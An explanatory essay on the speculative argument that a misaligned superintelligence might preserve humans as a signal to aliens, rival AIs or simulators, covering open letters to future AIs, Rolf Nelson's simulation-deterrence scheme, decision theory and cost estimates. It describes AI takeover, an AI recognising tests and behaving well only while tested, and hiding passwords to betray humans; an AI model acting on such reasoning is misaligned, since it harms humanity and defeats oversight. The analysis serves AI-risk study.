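# Keeping living or simulated humans as proof that an AI treated its creators well

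## What is the idea, and where does it come from?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a very powerful AI with no concern for humans might still keep a few of them, as evidence to other powerful agents that it treats weaker parties well. Suppose an AI that wants only to make paperclips takes control of the Earth and turns most of it into factories, but builds a sealed habitat where ten thousand people go on living. Millions of years later, its probes meet another civilisation, which has to decide whether to trade with the AI or fight it. The AI points to the habitat, where it has kept its makers' descendants alive long after they lost all power over it.

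In this scenario, an AI maintains a habitat for living or simulated humans so that a stranger may conclude it treated its creators well. It has no other use for the people. The idea appears mostly in forum posts and open letters to future AIs. Nobody can test it, and its defenders tend to make modest claims for it.

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals other than the ones its makers wanted it to have. A misaligned superintelligence is far more capable than humans and has goals that do not include human welfare. It need not be hostile. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Even this harmless-sounding goal could endanger people, because making paperclips takes matter and energy that people also need.

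### Why indifference is dangerous

Many AI safety researchers expect such an AI to kill everyone. Nate Soares, one of them, explains why in *But why would the AI kill us?* Plants and animals store energy that an AI could burn to think faster or launch its space probes sooner, and probes that leave sooner can reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. The solar system holds vastly more energy than the biosphere, but Soares argues that an indifferent AI will mine asteroids and also harvest the biosphere, as long as the harvest yields more energy than it uses. The AI will also enclose the sun in collectors (a Dyson sphere), which will freeze the Earth even if the AI never touches a living creature.

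Humans are also a threat to a superintelligence. They could hardly beat it themselves, but people who have built one can build another, which might be a serious opponent. Soares thinks destroying humanity is easier than policing it forever for secret AI projects.

Soares illustrates the one exception with horses. Their numbers collapsed after the car arrived, and the remaining horses are alive largely because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having humans around would keep them too. But Soares thinks getting an AI to care even slightly is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment, and he does not think researchers are on course to solve it.

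Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed the near-certainty of this in the comments. He put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people closer to 50 than 99 per cent. He mainly argued that if sparing humanity takes about a billionth of an AI's resources or less, even a tiny preference for or against humans will outweigh the gain from using their atoms. He still thought people could die in several ways, for example if a few days' head start matters in a war between AIs, or if a weak AI cannot make itself safe by gentler means. Soares replied that he had meant only to describe an utterly indifferent AI. He was not confident that humanity would be denied even a small future, such as life in an alien zoo.

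The two of them disagree less about what an indifferent AI would do than about whether real AIs would be that indifferent. The small share of resources needed to spare humans doesn't settle whether an AI would do it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence for the Earth's share of sunlight with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could spare the money, but he would refuse. An AI would need some reason to give up even a small amount of resources, and one possible reason is other agents' opinion of it.

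### What the AI might keep

A remnant is whatever the AI keeps of humanity. It could be living people, such as ten thousand in a habitat or the whole population on an untouched Earth. It could be stored records of people's brains (brain data), detailed enough in principle to reconstruct or simulate those people. Or it could be simulated humans, which are human minds run as computations, either copied from real people or made from scratch. Nobody thinks or feels anything while brain data is in storage, but the AI could later use it to run a simulation or rebuild a body.

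In his open letter *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), Alexey Turchin says he would like any AI that reads it to leave the Earth alone. If it won't, he asks it to keep people in a space habitat. If it won't do that either, he asks it to kill them reversibly, by freezing or scanning their brains, so that it can bring them back when its circumstances change.

Simulation comes into this subject in two ways that are easy to confuse. An AI might keep simulated humans, running them on computers it owns. Or it might suspect that it and the humans it sees are themselves simulated, and that whoever runs the simulation is watching how it treats them. In that case, the AI might well preserve people who look to it like ordinary flesh and blood, as evidence for the simulators of how it treats humans. Turchin uses both ideas, in different parts of his letter. An AI could even be in both situations at once,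 running simulated humans while suspecting that it is simulated itself.

### Display and its neighbours

Display means keeping a remnant of humanity because of what observers will conclude from it, not out of care for the people in it. An observer is any agent that might later judge the AI by its treatment of humans, such as an alien civilisation, another AI, or someone running a simulation. A signal is an act or fact from which an observer infers something hidden about the agent behind it. Here, the observer infers how the AI treats those who can neither harm nor reward it, which a stranger would want to know before ending up in that position.

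An AI might instead keep humans because it cares about them a little, and from a distance the result could look the same. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, treats human survival as a possible result of AIs endorsing human welfare at least slightly, where sparing people takes only matter or computing power. Christiano made a similar suggestion, since AIs probably acquire their preferences in a messy way and humans themselves spend money on many things they barely care about. The two motives would lead to different behavior if the AI were certain that nobody would ever look. An AI that cares a little would keep the habitat running, while one that keeps it for display would no longer have a reason to.

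The AI might also keep humans to trade. Turchin suggests that it could trade information about them with alien AIs, or sell the people themselves to a benevolent AI that wanted them. Soares, though pessimistic, agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Unlike trade, keeping humans as proof of good treatment doesn't depend on anyone else wanting them. The civilisation in the opening example could find humans dull or repulsive and still learn something from the fact that the AI had left them alive.

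An AI might also spare humans because killing them is irreversible. Early in its development, it knows that it will later understand far more than it does now and may find a use for humans that it has not yet thought of. Killing them would rule out that use, but if the AI spares them, it can still kill them later. Turchin relies heavily on this asymmetry. However, this reason protects humans only while the AI is uncertain, which may not be long for a superintelligence. Brain data might also serve its purposes almost as well as living people would.

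Fear of punishment is the hardest of these to separate from display. The AI may spare humans because it suspects that something stronger will retaliate if it does not, such as a hidden rival AI or aliens who keep the Earth as a kind of nature reserve. Turchin raises the alien possibility but gives less than 1 per cent to the idea that they are already here. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed exploiting this fear by promising to switch off, inside a simulation, any copy of a rogue AI that destroyed humanity. A punisher has to care about humans, or about some rule that protects them, whereas an observer who draws an inference from a display need only care about itself. In practice the two overlap, since a civilisation that refuses to deal with an AI because of what it did to its makers has penalised it, even if the civilisation only wanted to protect itself.

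Most people who have written to future AIs appeal to several of these motives at once, on the theory that an AI unmoved by one may respond to another.

### The letters

Turchin's list of earlier messages includes J. Storrs Hall's preface to his book *Beyond AI* (2007), an open letter to future AIs. Hall urged them not to "ditch the clunky, preliminary, primitive consciences we have given you", because a conscience would help them cooperate with one another. He did not ask for a habitat or a zoo, but the display argument starts from the same idea, that AIs have reason to behave well because of their dealings with other AIs and not because of anything humans can offer. The artist George Widener makes intricate pictures out of digits that he believes only a future AI will be able to solve, and he hopes the entertainment will give it an interest in keeping people alive.

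Turchin's own letter was under way by 2017 and had reached version 0.79 by September 2021. It assumes that any AI interested in improving itself will read what humans have written about self-improving AI. This worries Turchin because much of that literature describes, in some detail, how an AI might deceive its owners and take over the world, and he wanted to give the AI something better to read. He mainly addresses what he calls a Young AI, one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, and offers it around forty arguments for sparing humanity. He asks it to use about a millionth of its resources to *emulate* a benevolent AI, which would let it keep its final goal and use the rest to pursue that goal, even if the goal is making paperclips.

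The idea of keeping humans as proof enters through a bargain that he calls the "AI elf". Humans agree to build the AI, and in return it treats them well, whatever its other goals. The bargain also includes remote parties, such as aliens, the AI's own descendants and the owners of any simulation it may be in, who accept that the AI "preserved human values as evidence of its benevolence". There is no explicit agreement, so each party is supposed to work out for itself that the others would want the deal. This is a lot to expect, because the parties have never met and some may not exist.

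In the letter, Turchin worries that other people will use the same method to manipulate AIs for selfish ends. To prevent this, he claims that at least one of several statements about himself is true, including that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation and that he can work miracles. An AI reading this learns that he is willing to assert almost anything to influence it, and it may reasonably give less weight to his forty arguments as well.

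In 2023 James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller published a letter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. They argue that if an AI ever deals with other powerful agents, it will probably want them to respect its property, and it would be a poor advocate for property rights if it had exterminated its makers and taken their possessions. Keeping humans alive could instead be "a powerful trust signal to prospective collaborators". They apply the same argument to aliens, who might themselves be biological, and to agents that the AI will create. The AI may lose control of those agents over interstellar distances, so it would prefer them to be used to the idea that one does not destroy one's creator.

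Chakrabarti (2025) published an updated version of that letter, dated 23 April 2025, and kept some passages word for word. He widened the plea from humanity to the ecosystem that supports it. He also made the claims less confident, changing the 2023 text's powerful trust signal to "evidence or signal" and conceding that the AI will probably already know these arguments and may be able to refute them. He calls the exercise likely "quixotic", though perhaps a little more dignified than doing nothing.

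Turchin estimates in his letter that it, or a more sophisticated message like it, has about a 1 per cent chance of making an unsafe AI safer. In a forum exchange he said 1 to 10 per cent. A critic there put the chance at 0 to the nearest per cent, arguing that an AI able to wipe out humanity could also think of the argument about aliens itself, so the letter would be unnecessary if the argument is sound and wouldn't help if it isn't. Turchin answered that he was writing for the Young AI, which has to make irreversible choices while it is still limited and might not think of everything in time.

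The reply partly answers the critic's objection, but it covers only an AI clever enough to take over and to follow reasoning about distant civilisations, yet not clever enough to come up with that reasoning in time. A letter might also have an effect through training. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, and Chakrabarti hopes that his text will become part of that material and shape what later systems value, so that the AI absorbs the idea long before it can evaluate it. The critic's objection does not apply to this possibility, though one letter is a very small part of a model's training data.

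Neither estimate measures whether the display argument is correct. The same critic granted a small but non-negligible chance that reasoning about trade with aliens would turn out to be right, but he rejected the idea that a letter would make the difference. If he is right about the letter, the argument matters mainly as a prediction about what an AI would decide unprompted.

A later forum essay takes it in that spirit, but drops the letter form and argues, for human readers, that a misaligned superintelligence might preserve its progenitors if it gives some non-negligible probability to future observers. No aliens have to exist, because the AI's uncertainty about them is enough. The incentive is weakest for an AI that counts only the effects its actions cause. It is strongest for one that treats its choice as linked to the choices of similar AIs elsewhere, since by sparing its makers it would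 in a sense be deciding how those others behave too. The essay does not claim that any of this is likely, and describes the prospect as a conditional and temporary reprieve. Preservation could mean a thriving and largely self-governing humanity, or people whom the AI keeps alive in conditions they would not think worth living in.

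## Who might judge the AI, and why would it care?

Keeping humans for display makes sense only if some observer could help or harm the AI and would care how it treated them. Writers have suggested aliens, rival AIs on Earth, the AI's own creations and the owners of a simulation the AI might be in. Some of these are much more likely to exist than others, and the most likely don't always have the best reason to care about humans.

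### Aliens

A model by the economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues would give an AI some reason to expect other civilisations. It starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. Before a planet can produce a civilisation, life there probably has to get through several very unlikely steps. If there are six, a planet with twice as much time is about 64 times as likely to complete them all (2 to the power of 6). Most civilisations should therefore appear very late, on planets around small stars that burn for trillions of years. Yet humans appeared when the universe was less than 14 billion years old.

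Hanson's explanation is that some civilisations, which he calls grabby aliens, spread quickly, transform everything they reach and stop only when they run into one another. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can start, so civilisations can only arise early. Humans can't see them yet because they are rare and the light from their expansion hasn't arrived.

An AI that accepted this model would expect to meet other expanding civilisations eventually, and some might arise within hundreds of millions of years. The model relies on disputed reasoning about whether humans are typical observers, and it leaves out civilisations that spread quietly. But the AI doesn't have to be convinced by the model, since a modest chance of meeting another civilisation is enough reason to care how it would be judged.

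The most promising alien observer is a civilisation whose own AI still serves the species that built it. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin's letter to a paperclip maximizer that they suspect is simulating the world, argues that such an AI would probably judge the maximizer partly by its past treatment of biological civilisations. The alien AI would care because its makers are weak compared with any superintelligence, and if they came to share a border with the maximizer or depend on trade with it, they would be in much the same position as humans once were. It could reward a good record with trade or an alliance, and respond to a bad one by refusing all dealings or joining others against the maximizer. Biological aliens might also feel some kinship with humans, and the 2023 letter to a future superintelligence suggested that surviving humans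 could serve as ambassadors to them.

A misaligned alien AI is harder to impress, because it may have killed its own makers and has no reason to care whether humans died. The usual reply is that it only wants to predict how the other AI will behave, and an AI that destroyed its makers as soon as it could may also break an agreement as soon as it can.

I don't think this reply gets very far on its own, one might say, and there are good grounds for the doubt. 

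How an AI treated a much weaker species is most informative to someone who expects to become much weaker than the AI. Two superintelligences of similar strength can enforce agreements with each other through threats, and they may care about humans roughly as much as governments care about each other's animals. Australia has objected to Japanese whaling and to the treatment of its exported cattle in Indonesian abattoirs, but neither dispute came close to determining its overall relations with the other country. If most misaligned AIs destroy their creators, doing so also wouldn't show that a particular misaligned AI is unusually dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that AIs might inspect each other's minds, which would make their past treatment of their creators less important as evidence.

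The AI can't know in advance which kind of alien it will meet. A misaligned alien AI would probably be indifferent to the habitat, while an aligned one might care a great deal. The AI could treat the habitat as worthless only if it were nearly certain that no aligned civilisation would ever matter to it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a broader version of the alien observer, which he calls the cosmic host. It is the agent or group of agents, if any exist, whose preferences and agreements carry the most weight on the largest scale. Its members might be old alien civilisations or simulators. An AI from Earth would be a newcomer among them, and if their norms forbid exterminating one's makers, an AI that did so would have broken a rule it didn't yet know about. Nobody knows what the norms are, though, and nothing in the idea guarantees that they favour humans. Bostrom mainly addresses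 the people who build AI, who he thinks have reason to make one that would be a good member of this wider society.

### Rival AIs and the AI's own creations

Turchin points out that the observer could be another AI made by humans, perhaps in a different country or in secret. This possibility requires no assumptions about aliens, and it matters while the AI is still deciding what to do with humanity. A rival AI could offer it an alliance or a share of the Earth's resources, or start a war.

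A rival might not hold the destruction of humanity against the AI, though. Two misaligned AIs could agree to get rid of humans and split everything evenly. Each would then learn more about the other from whether it kept to the split than from how it had treated people they both wanted gone. A rival that served some group of humans would certainly object, but it would be protecting those humans, and the AI would be sparing them out of fear of that rival. The AI would also no longer have to worry about its rivals' opinion once it had defeated them.

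The AI's own creations would be a longer-lasting audience, and the AI might want to set them an example, as the 2023 letter suggested. Turchin expects a parent AI to test a child AI in a simulated world, where the child doesn't know who its creators are, and to switch the child off if it harms them. The parent wants a child that will still cooperate once it is the stronger of the two.

But setting an example would matter mainly if the parent AI has some influence over its child's values without being able to fix them exactly. If it can choose the child's goals, it doesn't need to set an example, and if it has no influence over them, the child may not care about the example.

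### Simulators and Rolf Nelson's scheme

An AI that tests its children this way might suspect that it is itself a child being tested. Rolf Nelson's scheme, which he posted to a mailing list in 2007, is meant to create a similar suspicion.

Nelson imagined two possible futures. In one, humans build a friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI that only wants to calculate some quantity, C, to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect. He asked what a person in 2007 could do to deter it, and proposed the following:

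1. The person publicly promises that if the good future comes about, they will ask the friendly AI to make a copy of the rogue AI from the bad future.
2. The friendly AI gives the copy the same goals, beliefs and observations that the original would have had, so that the copy has no reliable way to tell that it is a copy. It runs the copy until the point where it would decide whether to destroy humanity.
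3. If the copy attacks, its keepers pull the plug and it never finishes calculating C. If it becomes friendly and finds a harmless way to do the calculation, they let it finish.
4. In the bad future, the real rogue AI has read the whole internet, so it knows about the promise. It can't be sure whether it is the original in 2040 or a copy in 2050, and it has to choose without knowing.

A made-up example illustrates how little doubt this might take. Suppose the rogue AI has a 90 per cent chance of finishing C if it spares humans, whether or not it is a copy. If it destroys them, its chance is 95 per cent if it is real and zero if it is a copy. Destroying humanity then gives it a better chance only if it thinks it is less than about 5 per cent likely to be a copy. If sparing humans lowers its chance only from 95 to 94.9 per cent, a suspicion of about one in a thousand is enough to make sparing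 them the better choice.

Nelson's choice of goal for the rogue AI helps his argument, because a calculation is equally real inside a simulation, so a simulated copy would lose something it wants if its keepers switched it off. A paperclip maximizer might not count simulated paperclips. Donald Hobson, commenting on an early version of Turchin's letter, argued that an AI which values only real things will act as if it is real even if it suspects otherwise, because nothing it does in a simulation matters to it. Turchin answers that aliens or other AIs could still be watching it in the real world. That is a fair point, but it no longer relies on the simulation to put pressure on the AI. Forum users suggested replacing the threat with a trade, in which the friendly AI advances the rogue AI's goal in the friendly AI's world if the rogue AI spares humans in the other one. This could appeal to a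 paperclip maximizer too if the friendly AI made real paperclips.

Nelson's blog post *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists ways the scheme could fail, including that nobody bothers to run the simulations, that they cost too much, or that it is unethical to create the minds they need. The rogue AI might treat the promise as coercion and ignore it or retaliate. Nelson also noted that humans never change their behavior because of arguments that they live in a simulation, and that other minds may be the same. His 2007 list added that the AI might destroy the world before considering the question. He thought the scheme was unlikely to succeed, but likely enough to be worth trying.

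Critics raised two further problems. The AI could alter itself, before it looks at the outside world, so that it can't understand such threats, though this would protect it only if the simulators then gave up on punishing it. It might also learn to spot the test and treat humans well only while the test lasts, much as some carmakers' engine software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Turchin tries to prevent this by having testers nest simulations inside one another, in unknown numbers, so that an AI that sees through one can't be sure it has reached the real world.

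The philosopher Adam Elga described a similar problem in 2004, with a human in place of the AI. Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him who will be tortured unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil ought to surrender because he can't tell which of the two he is, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga wouldn't give in himself.

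Nelson also had a more flexible version of his promise. He would ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise would have worked best, then act as though he had made it, rather than choosing a threat himself. He later limited this to promises that would use about 0.00001 of people's future resources and improve humanity's prospects by at least that proportion. For example, a promise that cut the risk of extinction from 50 to 49.9995 per cent would qualify.

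Turchin makes the scheme less dependent on Nelson, or on humans succeeding at all. A friendly AI anywhere in the universe could run copies of many plausible rogue AIs. It would be willing to devote a lot of resources to them because human welfare is its main goal, whereas a rogue AI gives up very little by treating humans well. He estimates that there is at least a 50 per cent chance that an AI is in a simulation, a 10 per cent chance that such a simulation tests its behaviour, and a 10 per cent chance that the test is mainly about violence towards its creators, which multiply to 0.5 per cent. If good treatment uses a millionth of the AI's resources, he says, the AI gains 5,000 times what it uses. The arithmetic is right, but the three numbers are his own guesses, and the gain disappears for an AI that agrees with Hobson.

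A simulator might have no interest in rewarding kindness. Miller and Turchin imagine a paperclip maximizer that simulates civilisations like humanity to learn what kinds of AI they tend to build, since it may have to face those AIs later. They argue that even this AI should treat its simulated humans well, in case it is in a simulation too and someone at a higher level is judging it.

Simulators could also favour ruthlessness and switch off an AI that was unwilling to kill. A cruel observer might enjoy human suffering. Turchin sees a similar danger in a forum post arguing that a benevolent superintelligence may already dominate the universe, so defying it is futile. An AI could reason the same way about a malevolent superintelligence.

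Defenders of the display argument reply that an AI that can't tell what its observers want should avoid doing anything irreversible. This helps, but an observer looking for ruthlessness might count that caution against the AI. A stronger argument is that even a ruthless observer, if it is testing the AI in order to use it later, would rather not own one that destroys its makers.

### How the AI makes decisions

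In most of these cases, the AI spares humans because an observer might find out what it did and treat it differently. Some writers think it could have a reason to spare them even if no observer ever found out. Whether that is right depends on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose when they are uncertain.

An agent following causal decision theory chooses the act that will bring about the best results. Under evidential decision theory, it chooses the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen, because of what that would indicate about the world. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) explains that both theories look for the act with the best spread of possible outcomes, but that the causal theory holds fixed everything outside the agent's control. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everything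 that reasons the way it does, including its copies and accurate predictions of it. Under updateless decision theory, a close relative, it follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned what situation it was in.

A dilemma involving twins shows the difference most clearly. *Decisions are not about changing the world* takes it from a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. An agent and her twin must each choose whether to cooperate, and neither can influence the other. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. A causal reasoner refuses, while a functional reasoner cooperates because her twin thinks as she does and will reach the same answer.

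Now suppose an AI has taken over the Earth, and a habitat for humans would use 1 unit of its resources. It expects to meet an alien AI one day, and there is an even chance that it will be the weaker one. If it is weaker, a ruthless alien will take 100 units from it, and a restrained one will take nothing. It thinks half of alien AIs are restrained. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the alien will never find out what happened to humans.

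An AI that reasons causally destroys the humans, because it expects to lose 25 units to the alien whatever it does, and the habitat would add 1 unit to that loss. If the alien could find out what the AI had done, the AI might keep them instead. It would do better to keep them if the habitat made a ruthless response more than 2 percentage points less likely.

An evidential reasoner may treat its own choice as evidence of how other AIs behave. Suppose it thinks that 55 per cent of alien AIs are restrained if it spares humans, and 45 per cent if it doesn't. Its expected loss is then 23.5 units with the habitat, including the resources the habitat uses, and 27.5 without, so it spares the humans. But suppose it also thinks that AIs soft enough to spare their makers tend to end up weaker, and puts its own chance of being the weaker party at 65 per cent if it spares humans. Its expected loss with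 the habitat then rises to about 30 units, so it destroys the humans.

A functional reasoner ignores clues of that kind and asks how many alien AIs decide the way it does. If a tenth of them do, and the rest are evenly split, choosing restraint raises the share of alien AIs that are restrained from 45 to 55 per cent. The totals are again 23.5 and 27.5, so it spares humans. If no alien AI shares its reasoning, it reaches the same answer as the causal reasoner.

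An updateless reasoner would keep to the plan even after learning that it didn't need to. It might meet the alien, discover that it is stronger, and still show restraint, because that is the plan it would have wanted all such AIs to follow before any of them knew which would be stronger. Similarly, it might keep sparing humans after proving that it isn't in a simulation.

However, the example treats sparing one's makers and sparing a weaker AI as the same decision. An alien that reasons exactly like the Earth's AI could easily spare a weaker AI but not its own makers, since the weaker AI may still have something to offer.

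Nor is it clear that many superintelligences would reason this way. *On Functional Decision Theory* 

is a sceptical essay about the theory, and its writer explains the case for it with a version of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it foresees that the person choosing will leave behind another box, which contains $1,000. Both boxes are transparent, so the person can see the million before choosing. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more at that point, yet almost everyone who would do so finds the first box empty. Supporters of functional decision theory conclude that taking one box is rational, since people who do it end up richer. The essay's writer thinks it is rational to take both, and that the predictor simply rewards irrational people. An AI that has just taken over is in a similar position to the person looking at the million, because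 it already has what it wants and is wondering whether to give up a little of it.

Even if functional decision theory is correct, the AIs that spread through the universe might not use it, because grabby aliens are whichever ones expanded fastest. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that following such a theory can maximise an agent's expected success by its own standards without helping it acquire more resources than its competitors.

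### Acausal trade

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents that can't communicate with or affect each other. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will reciprocate only if it does. Miller and Turchin offer the paperclip maximizer a deal of this kind. Humans who avoided building such an AI in their part of reality would make some paperclips there if they predicted that the maximizer would treat its simulated humans well by their standards. The trade version of Nelson's scheme works in the same way.

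Each party needs to understand the other well enough to know what it wants and whether it will do its part. Superintelligences might be able to do this, since they could work out what kinds of minds are common in the universe, but it is much harder for humans.

Bostrom's 2014 paper on what he called the Hail Mary approach uses other superintelligences differently. As Turchin describes it, people who don't know how to give an AI good values would try to give it the goal of following the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere in the multiverse, hoping that some of those AIs had more successful makers. Bostrom's approach requires humans to build this one goal into the AI, while the display argument is supposed to work on an AI with almost any goal. Turchin borrows the idea of distant AIs without this goal, and thinks it is enough that they might observe the Earth's AI and trust it less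 if it behaves badly.

### Why decision theory might not save anyone

Soares, with help from Yudkowsky, has argued at length against expecting any of this to save humanity. He uses "logical decision theory" as a general name for functional and updateless decision theories. Noosphere89, a forum writer who disagrees, summarises him as claiming that these theories don't get humans nice things.

Soares thinks people mistake agents that follow logical decision theories for friendly ones, though they cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the million is in the box whatever the predictor expects, so such an agent takes both boxes. With the standard prizes, it takes only one if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, because the predictor's choice then depends, at least slightly, on the agent's. It would also refuse to cooperate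 with a rock that has the word "cooperate" written on it, since the rock will cooperate anyway.

Soares thinks humanity is in the position of the rock. Turchin compares the AI to a hitchhiker in the desert, whom a driver rescues in return for payment on arrival in town. Humans have already given the AI its existence, so it should now treat them well in return. In the original puzzle, though, the driver can read the hitchhiker's character and wouldn't have stopped for someone who planned to cheat. Humans can't read an AI that well, and they would release a treacherous AI as readily as an honest one if both looked the same, so the AI gains nothing by being honest. If they could read it that well, Soares says, they could probably build an AI that cared about them, and no bargain would be needed.

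An observer in space might understand the AI's mind better than humans can, but Soares doesn't think this helps humans. The AI could put a password in its mind where only another superintelligence could find it, and cooperate only with those who did. It would then cooperate reliably with aliens and still betray humans.

He concedes that an AI would cooperate with the rock if it expected mostly to meet agents that would judge it by how it treated the rock, which is very close to the display argument. But he doubts that there are many such agents. He also argues that trade with them would have to be worth more than half of the universe the AI could otherwise reach, because humans would be asking for that share in the bargain he is criticising.

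The second objection is much weaker against display, which needs only a small remnant, so aliens who cared would need to offer far less. Even leaving the whole Earth its sunlight would take about half a billionth of the sun's output, according to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. His doubt about how many aliens would care is harder to answer, because nobody has any evidence either way. He makes a similar point about simulators, arguing that too few of them care about humans in particular to give up resources for their survival, when there are so many other things to care about. An observer who only wants to know how the AI treats the weak doesn't need to care about humans in particular, but does need to think humans are a useful test.

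One participant in the forum discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* gave the trade arguments more credit. He estimated about a 40 per cent chance that a misaligned AI takeover kills more than half of all people, and about a 20 per cent chance that it kills more than 99 per cent. His reasons included ordinary and acausal trade, and the possibility that AIs will be slightly kind for moral reasons. He also said it would be "totally insane" to depend on this.

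## What would a remnant cost, and would a misaligned AI pay?

An observer's good opinion gives the AI a reason to keep humans only if the AI values that opinion more than the resources needed to keep them. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would build or how fast, so most of the figures below are guesses or calculations based on guesses. The people who made them disagree about much else, but they mostly agree that keeping humans would take a very small share of what the AI could eventually own.

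### Matter and sunlight

Turchin starts from the International Space Station, which weighs about 300 tonnes and supports six people, or 50 tonnes per person. He assumes that an AI could build with less material and allows 10 tonnes per person, or about 100 billion tonnes for a population rounded up to ten billion. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much and makes up about half of the easily reachable solid material in the inner Solar System. Housing everybody in space would therefore take a little less than 1 part in 100 billion of that material.

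He calls this the price of humanity's atoms, but nearly all of it is for housing. By his own estimate, all human bodies together weigh about a billion tonnes, a hundredth as much as the habitats. His habitat estimate is also rough. In a forum exchange he assumed an apartment for each person and arrived at a billionth of the Earth's mass, 60 times the figure in his letter.

At 10 tonnes per person, a small group of 500 would need one space base of 5,000 tonnes. The sealed habitat for ten thousand people in this report's opening example would weigh 100,000 tonnes, about 1 part in 10¹⁷ of the nearby solid matter.

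Turchin allows a few milligrams of very dense memory for stored data, enough for some exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Divided among eight billion people, a few exabytes is less than a gigabyte each, surely too little for a detailed record of a brain. One of his critics guessed that everyone's genome and brain wiring would fill a few yottabytes, or a few million exabytes. At Turchin's density, that much memory would weigh a few kilograms.

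Leaving the Earth whole would take the most resources. The Earth has nearly as much mass as the other rocky planets combined, and Turchin expects an AI in a rush to build a Dyson sphere to want the material, though the Earth's gravity makes it hard to mine. The planet would also need half a billionth of the sun's output, by Yudkowsky's calculation. People could live on much less. He notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone. That is roughly 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the sun's output, although growing food with that energy would waste much of it.

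### The cost of waiting

Keeping people alive would probably set an AI back more in time than in materials. After taking over, the AI would want to expand, and the quickest way to do that might be to cover the Earth in factories and ignore what happened to the climate. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects this to kill everyone unless the AI has some motive to prevent it. He thinks the AI would mainly give up time by keeping people alive.

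He also describes how the AI could spare people with little delay. It would build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, slow down while it moved people into them, and then finish wrecking the Earth's surface. He guesses this would delay the AI by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. If it kept the Earth habitable and expanded more in space, he guesses the delay would be less than three years and probably less than one. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. He added that people who expect AI to improve as abruptly as Soares does should expect a delay of hours or days.

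David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one in 5 billion of those the AI could otherwise reach. At that rate, a one-month delay would lose 1 part in 60 billion and a three-year delay 6 parts in 10 billion, both below the billionth that Greenblatt gives as a likely ceiling.

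Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads (computer copies of scanned brains) would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. On Ord's figures, that is equivalent to a delay of less than two days, which seems quick for scanning eight billion brains. When a commenter questioned the comparison with keeping people's bodies alive, Greenblatt replied that either option would mostly require a short delay, to build shelters or to scan everyone, and that the two delays seemed comparable. After the delay, even giving humans a star of their own would take less than 1 part in 10²⁰ of the AI's resources.

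The table compares these estimates. The shares are of different totals, so a smaller share isn't always a smaller sacrifice.

| What the AI keeps | Arithmetic | Share | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth, still habitable | 3 years' delay ÷ 5 billion | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of reachable galaxies | Greenblatt, Matolcsi |
| The Earth's sunlight | a gap in the Dyson sphere | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's output | Yudkowsky |
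| Everyone, in shelters (delay) | 1 month's delay ÷ 5 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of reachable galaxies | Greenblatt, Matolcsi |
| Everyone, in space habitats (materials) | 10 tonnes × 10 billion people ÷ 1.2 × 10²² tonnes | 8 × 10⁻¹² of nearby solid matter | Turchin |
| Everyone, as uploads | less than 2 days' delay | 10⁻¹² of long-run resources | Greenblatt |
| A few hundred people | 5,000 tonnes ÷ 1.2 × 10²² tonnes | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ of nearby solid matter | Turchin |
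| Stored data | a few milligrams to a few kilograms ÷ 1.2 × 10²² tonnes | less than 10⁻²⁴ of nearby solid matter | Turchin |

Matolcsi points out that an AI loses more by delaying if other civilisations are expanding towards it, because they claim territory while it waits. He puts the loss at no more than 1 part in 100 million a year, which is 50 times Ord's figure. An AI that expects to meet aliens therefore loses more by stopping to make a remnant, though it also has more reason to keep one for them to see.

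### When keeping humans pays

Whether the AI should pay these prices for display depends on a simple comparison. It should keep a remnant if

p × L > C + R

where p is the chance that the remnant changes how some observer responds to the AI, L is what the AI would lose if the observer responded badly, C is the cost of the remnant, and R is the loss the AI should expect from the danger those humans pose. L, C and R are all shares of what the AI has or could get. Turchin writes a longer version that also counts other uses the AI might have for people, but those have nothing to do with display.

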